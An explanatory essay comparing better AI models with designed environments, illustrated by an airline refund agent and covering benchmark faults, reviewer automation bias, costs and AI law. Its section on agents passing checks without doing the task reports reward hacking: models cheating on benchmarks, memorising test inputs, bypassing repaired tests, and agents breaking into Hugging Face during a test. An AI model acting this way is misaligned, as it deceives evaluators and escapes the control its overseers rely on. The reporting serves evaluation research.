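Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, comes from a problem that human developers have already solved. The agent's solution is graded by hidden tests taken from the developers' fix. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before its code is tested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this case and another in which the tests cover three separate faults but the task description includes only one.

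Both sets of tests treat one team's way of doing the work as the only right way. An airline could make the same mistake by requiring a death certificate for every bereavement refund because all earlier claimants had sent one. Its system would then reject a valid letter from a coroner.

More testing before launch can't fully solve this. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) explain why in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. They expect even a system that has passed every test before launch to fail in use, because the tests cover only "a limited snapshot" of what it will meet. They distinguish unfamiliar inputs that the old rules still fit, such as a refund claim written in an unusual style, from changes that invalidate the rules, such as a new type of ticket. They propose software that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows a human operator how the agent reached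 its answer. The proposal is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

Defenders of rigid rules can reply that a rule that blocks correct answers usually leaves evidence, such as customer complaints and a pile of rejected claims, while a model's wrong guess in an unforeseen case may leave none. OpenAI found its faulty tests by examining the 138 tasks its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. An airline could similarly review the claims its agent keeps failing to complete, and let customers reach a person in the meantime.

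### Checks that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of those 138 tasks. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 benchmark tasks it checked, or 59.4%. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, but it means at least 16% of the full 500 were faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%. Three experts had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

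OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Both counts are well below the 480 that Dan and colleagues fixed or discarded.

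These faults make a pass hard to interpret. If a test requires a detail that the task description leaves out, an agent that passes may have guessed it or remembered it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed it recalled the software release that introduced the setting. If a test checks too little, an incomplete fix can pass. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests checked too little, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites the same research for its estimate that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks without fixing the reported problem.

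The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those percentage points came from broken tasks.

Work that passes a sound test may still be unusable. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, without telling them who wrote the changes. After adjusting for how often the maintainers refused human work, METR found that they would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so newer agents in a normal review process would probably do better.

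Agents don't necessarily write better tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) replaced an email-handling function with one that only returned zero. GPT-5.4's tests for the function still passed, because everything they checked was also true of the broken version. A model that reviews finished work can also be too lenient. An engineer at Anthropic watched Claude find real faults in an application, conclude that they didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer had to revise Claude's instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable, and it still missed some bugs.

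The audits are weaker evidence against checks that an organisation writes for its own work. As OpenAI notes, developers wrote many of the benchmark tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. An airline can decide what counts as a correct refund and then test its checker the way *SWE Atlas* tests agents. It could take 200 past refunds that staff have verified, corrupt half of them, and count how many good ones the checker rejects and how many bad ones it accepts. These counts give the two rates used in the earlier checker formula, which few organisations can know without a test like this.

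### People who approve what the machine suggests

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch what automatic checks miss. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this can fail. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, so the operator gets less practice but has to take over in the hardest situations. Bainbridge also cites research showing that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

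Reviewing a better model's decisions is duller because there are fewer errors to find. If an agent gets one refund in 20 wrong, a supervisor who reviews 50 a day will see two or three errors daily. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the supervisor will see about one error a month and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

Reviewers who are paying attention can also follow a machine's mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, but even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

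Human reviewers make the opposite error too. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68%. They worked without the usual automatic tests, which may have made them more cautious, but human approval is still a noisy standard.

These problems are a reason to design the review more carefully rather than abolish it. A supervisor could decide some refunds before seeing the agent's answer, which would show how often the answer influences the decision. The airline could also add known errors to the queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. Supervisors would then have errors to find, and the airline could measure how many they miss.

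### Structure that goes out of date

Written guidance can become wrong when the thing it describes changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and two Chinese universities, studied guides that tell coding agents how to use a piece of software. Experts first checked each guide against one version of the software. An AI agent then received the complete list of code changes in the next version and had to correct the guide. The study covered 105 releases of 57 programs.

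Every release made part of the guide wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The researchers selected these releases, so the result doesn't mean that every software update does this. An outdated guide still loads normally, and nothing warns the agent that follows it. Six leading agents scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that rewards changing outdated lines and penalises changing other lines. They overlooked some affected files and rewrote too much in others. In the 20 hardest cases, telling the agents which files to correct helped, but many errors remained.

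An airline would often have a harder job than these agents, because it doesn't get a complete list of what has changed. When it changes a baggage rule, a summary in its agent's instructions may keep the old rule for months. The airline can avoid some of these errors by having the agent look up rules in the live fare system instead of relying on copies. It can also have software reject data in an unexpected format, so that a change in the booking system causes a visible failure instead of a wrong refund.

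Models also change, and structure built for an old model may become useless with a new one. For example, Anthropic's harness started fresh agents partway through long jobs. Anthropic says this helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.5.

Removing such structure takes work too. When the Anthropic engineer first cut the harness back heavily, performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short stages, and the reviewing agent could check the application once at the end. The reviewer had become unnecessary on tasks the model handled reliably, but it still caught problems on harder ones.

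This is evidence of wasted money rather than worse results. Medprompt is a clearer example of harm, since the worked examples that had helped GPT-4 lowered o1-preview's score. Extra structure can hurt current models too. In 5 of Cuadron and Gupta's 12 comparisons, a fuller harness did clearly worse than the minimal one. However, they compared harnesses at one point in time, so the results don't show that those harnesses became harmful as models improved.

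Researchers do not yet know whether organisations must rebuild their harnesses for every new model or can do most of the work once. *DarwinX* (2026), a study of automated harness design, used a harness selected with a GPT model unchanged with Claude Opus, but did not measure how much of a harness still works after a change of model.

The rules in a designed environment go out of date. Relying on the model alone doesn't avoid this, because what it learned in training also goes out of date and is harder to correct. The rules are safer when someone is responsible for each one and retests it whenever the policy or the model changes.

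### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

All the faults described so far could occur with an agent that is trying to do the job. An agent can also exploit a weakness in the check itself, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Its estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores those attempts:

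| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A pass/fail check that missed the cheating would have produced the last figure, making Sol look more than 20 times as capable as it does under the usual rule. Other evidence led METR to believe that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

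The consequences can go beyond a misleading score, as in the Hugging Face break-in that Vaykhansky and Shaket cite. In 2026, misconfigured test environments also let the agents being tested reach real systems.

Blocking the one shortcut that designers have seen may not be enough to repair a weak check. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe a repair that blocked a recorded shortcut, but a new attempt then reached the same protected information another way. They recommend running fresh agents on every repaired task and inspecting how they pass. In their three case studies, no agent bypassed the final repairs, and at least one agent could still complete each task honestly. Three cases are too few to show that this approach always works.

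### Whether more capable agents cheat more

A better agent has less need to cheat because it can do more of the work, but it may also be better at finding shortcuts. Suppose the stronger model in the earlier refund example, which is right 90% of the time, has learned what passes the checker. If the checker accepts more than about 19% of its wrong decisions but still only 5% of the weaker model's, the stronger model's accepted decisions will be less reliable, even though it makes a third as many errors.

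Luo and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, looked for evidence of cheating in 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They confirmed a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose sharply and then fell:

| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
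|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rise fits the concern that more capable agents find more shortcuts, but the fall shows that they don't always do so. Because the agents didn't all have the same access to the internet or to old versions of the code, Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better-behaved models. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of them. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the cheating rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

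*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. Contrary to the first trend, the gap was smaller for stronger models, but it never disappeared. Among the worst runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

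Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an honest agent that builds features badly will also fail the hidden tests. Their result is therefore good evidence that more capable models reduce the harm from incomplete tests, but weaker evidence that they cheat deliberately less often.

How a developer trains a model may matter more than how capable it is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never exploited a loophole, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. The survey treats this as suggestive but doesn't infer a general effect of scale. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict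 its behaviour in another, so a buyer can't rely on a single published rate.

The evidence suggests that whether better models help depends on the type of failure. They can handle more unforeseen cases and help find faulty tests, but they are still unreliable at updating old guidance and may make human reviewers less watchful. Cheating has both risen and fallen as models improved, and no study has isolated capability as the cause. METR gives a reason for caution about the recent fall. If future models cheat much less often in tests, an outside evaluator may not be able to tell whether they have become more honest or learned to avoid detection. An organisation can reduce its risk by keeping some test cases where the agent can't read them and by having people redo a random sample of the work that passed.

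## What each route costs, who can take it and what the law requires

Hidden tests and repeated work take staff time, and a more capable model usually costs more to run. The choice is also different for a company that trains models, a hospital or airline that uses them, and a government that writes the rules.

### Who can take each route

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can improve the model, the harness or both together. A hospital can only choose among the models on sale, but it controls much of what surrounds them, including its records, its procedures and the point at which a doctor steps in. A government has the same options as a hospital when it uses AI itself. It also decides, for everyone else, who must take precautions and who pays when those precautions fail.

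Almost no organisation can afford to train a leading model. A July 2026 Illinois law on the largest AI developers applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The chip figures are round assumptions, and the total excludes staff, failed experiments and data-centre construction. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

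Even a well-funded developer doesn't know how a particular clinic works. Penda Health learned that its AI check had to appear before the clinician explained the treatment to the patient, and OpenAI could not have discovered that by training GPT-4o on more data.

A hospital that budgets only for a subscription also leaves out the cost of paying staff. Hasan and colleagues point out that engineers, data managers and compliance staff deal with the complexity hidden behind a simple chat window. A clinic with no engineers can buy a finished product such as OpenEvidence, whose maker spreads the cost of sources and checks over many customers, but the maker won't know the clinic's own procedures either.

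### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Most organisations pay for training indirectly, through the price of using a model. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50, across six benchmarks and a range of scores. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher on PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million.

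Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. They work at MIT, mostly in its FutureTech group, and measured something slightly different:

| | Epoch AI | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|
| Price measured | Per token | For a whole benchmark run |
| Reasoning models | Excluded | Included |
| Period | November 2021 to February 2025 | April 2024 to November 2025 |
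| Annual fall in price | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | 5 to 10 times |

The MIT researchers give three reasons for their lower figure. A reasoning model may cost less per token but write many more tokens, and only the price of a whole run reflects both. Their data also leave out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

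The second reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results. When Epoch dropped its data from before January 2024, the median price decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to a factor of 200. Epoch also checked the cost of whole benchmark runs for six of its trends, and found at most a twofold difference from the trend in token prices. Most likely, either reasoning models changed the trend or prices fell fastest in 2024 and more slowly afterwards, but neither study tests this. The rate of decline also varies widely around the averages. On the science questions, the MIT group found that the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7 for the lowest.

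An organisation that is content with last year's capability can therefore expect to pay much less, whichever study is right, but one that always buys the best model may save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark has stayed level or risen, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

Testing is expensive too. For some models, a run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars. At $2,000 for its 500 tasks, each task costs $4, so the 30,000 trials needed to show that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases would cost $120,000. Refund claims are shorter and should cost much less to test, but staff first have to establish the right answers, which would take 1,000 hours for 30,000 old claims at two minutes each. The airline can reuse those answers to test its next model, as long as its refund policy stays the same.

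### When a designed environment pays for itself

Suppose an airline's AI agent handles 50,000 refund claims a month and gets 5% of them wrong, and the average mistake costs $40. An environment with current fare rules, a payment limit and a checker would reduce the error rate to 2%. It would cost $300,000 to build, $10,000 a month to maintain, and $0.20 per claim in extra model calls and staff time. All these figures are illustrative.

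Preventing errors on 3% of claims saves an average of $1.20 per claim. After the extra $0.20, the airline keeps $1.00. If F is the building cost, N the number of claims a month, s the saving per claim and u the monthly upkeep, the number of months the airline needs to recover its money is

F / (N × s − u)

The answer depends heavily on volume:

| Claims a month | Net saving a month | Months to recover $300,000 |
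|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0 | Never |
| 20,000 | $10,000 | 30 |
| 50,000 | $40,000 | 7.5 |
| 200,000 | $190,000 | 1.6 |

Some real services are far larger. Hasan and colleagues report that a bot at the payments company Klarna handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in one month of 2024. At that volume, $300,000 spread over only the first month's chats comes to 13 cents per chat.

Suppose a better model is released at the same price. By itself it gets 1.5% of claims wrong, and the environment again prevents 60% of the errors, which leaves 0.6%. The environment now saves $0.16 per claim after running costs, or $8,000 a month at 50,000 claims. That is less than its upkeep, so the airline should stop maintaining it. If the model is released after six months, the airline has recovered $240,000 of its $300,000. If it is released after a year, the airline is $180,000 ahead.

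Nobody knows when such a model will arrive, but a rough probability is enough to decide whether to build the environment. If the chance is 10% each month, the environment will last ten months on average. At 50,000 claims a month, its expected saving is $400,000, so it is worth building. At 20,000 claims, the expected saving is $100,000, and the airline would do better to wait or build something cheaper.

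The result changes if mistakes are expensive. If the average mistake costs $400, the environment would still save $160,000 a month after upkeep, even with the better model. The example also treats the environment as a single purchase, although some parts, such as the payment limit, would stay useful after the model improves.

The disagreement about how fast prices fall matters little here. If the better model cost $0.50 per claim today, the same capability would cost 5 to 10 cents in a year at the MIT rate and 1 cent at Epoch's median, a difference of at most 9 cents. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point saves 40 cents per claim, so the airline should care more about when a model becomes accurate enough than about which price estimate is right.

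A project can also end early for reasons unrelated to new models. Teo cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that organisations will scrap over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 because of unclear value, rising costs and weak risk controls. The risk of cancellation is a reason to build the cheapest useful part first.

### Rules on models or rules on uses

Governments face a similar choice between putting duties on the companies that make models and putting them on the people who use models for particular decisions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting duties on users. Their main reason is that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks.

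Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee with a personalised email. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Making models refuse all such requests would block honest users. Giving the model access to the user's personal data might help it judge, but would create a new privacy risk. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as the main defences.

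Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators should concentrate on how AI is used, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know every setting in which people will use it and so can't manage the risks of each one. They allow some exceptions, such as requiring developers to be transparent. They also oppose limiting powerful models to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one model could then affect everyone who depends on it.

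They also criticise crude rules on use. A law that classifies all of insurance as "high-risk" treats software that reads a scanned form the same as software that rejects a claim. If a law recognises only fully automated decisions and human ones, companies have less reason to develop better forms of oversight, such as sending only the doubtful cases to a person.

According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, and their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, points out that their account of how people will stay in control excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept the two consider incoherent as usually described. Readers who expect such systems will find the argument less reassuring.

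Duties on frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models, are easiest to justify for harms that occur before any customer is involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own test. No customer had deployed them, so rules on deployers would not have helped. Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, but it had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. Another reason to place duties on developers is that they can correct a fault once for everyone, while thousands of customers would each have to find it and work around it.

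Supporters of these duties also want governments to check what developers claim. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding EU duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

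The two sides agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which make up much of the recent US state legislation on frontier developers. They have the better argument about ordinary decisions on refunds and prescriptions, because most of the facts that determine whether those decisions are safe are found at the airline or the clinic. Their argument is much weaker for a dangerous agent inside a developer's laboratory.

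### How current law divides the work

Existing laws use both approaches:

| Law | Who has the main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of the system | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Medical-device law | Maker of the device | Now |
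| Illinois SB 315 | The largest model developers | Partly from January 2027, mostly from January 2028 |

According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

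It is unclear how much the Commission can check in practice. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. A developer could comply with all of these rules and still have a model that misreads an airline's fare conditions.

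The Act's rules on high-risk uses are closer to environment design. They cover areas such as hiring, credit, education and health insurance, as well as regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. They require risk management, suitable data, records of what the system did, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. A better model can help with accuracy and robustness, but the provider and deployer have to arrange the records and the oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

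Having a person approve every decision won't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk group. Under draft Commission guidance described in The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test is how much the system actually influences the decision. That is sensible, given how often experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

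The Act doesn't list refund agents as a high-risk use, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to an airline that uses one. Since August 2026, though, the Act has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

An organisation that designs its own environment can have more duties under the Act. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. An employer that builds a tool for ranking job applicants around a general chatbot could therefore have more duties than one that buys a finished product. The transition rules may also discourage companies from upgrading their models. A high-risk system on the market before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and regulators could decide that replacing the model is such a change.

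Under the newest provisions of the EU AI Act, changes to a model and changes to its environment can both count as safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system for that use, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it by using the system to make the material. Safeguards can include changing the model, by cleaning its training data and teaching it to refuse, or changing its environment, by filtering output and detecting abuse.

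In both the EU and the US, whether software counts as a medical device has long depended mainly on the purpose its maker intends. A general chatbot that can discuss a cough usually isn't one, but a product sold for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays is, even if both use the same model. The maker has to provide evidence that the product works for that purpose, which is easier when the task is narrow and the inputs are controlled. Replacing the model may require another review, although the US regulator can approve a plan for specified changes in advance. A more capable model is therefore less useful to a device maker who hasn't yet shown that it works in the approved product.

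Illinois SB 315 regulates AI developers, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay independent auditors to check each year that they comply, a requirement no other US state has. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger.

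The plan must also cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A law about models can encourage environment design too, since isolated test systems and restricted permissions are the obvious precautions. The penalties are small for companies of this size. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

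Rules on how AI is used have weakened in the US. Colorado's 2024 law put duties on both developers and deployers of AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Because of this change and the EU's postponement, the main new duties to take effect in 2026 were on developers, the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Connecticut, however, passed a broad AI law, and older laws on contracts, discrimination and medicine still apply to decisions made with AI.

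Congress may change the division again. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would still let states regulate deployers and users. On 19 November, one of its sponsors proposed allowing stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Three days later, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Industry representatives want a single standard, and the head of one trade group warns that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,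 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

### Where responsibility falls

Under most of these laws, the developer is responsible for the model's general risks and for its own disclosures about them, while whoever offers or deploys the model for a particular purpose is responsible for that use. This matches what each can control, but some failures involve both parties. If a developer's update makes a model misread one fare rule, the airline may not know about the update, and the developer may never have seen the rule. Customers will still expect the airline to pay, as Air Canada had to.

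Contracts can fill part of this gap. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the new audits and disclosures will change what business customers ask of their AI suppliers. An airline could ask for the published audit summary, but an audit of catastrophic risks won't show how often the model approves the wrong refund. The airline would gain more from a promise of advance notice of any model change, enough time to run its own test claims, and the right to stay on the old version if the new one fails them.
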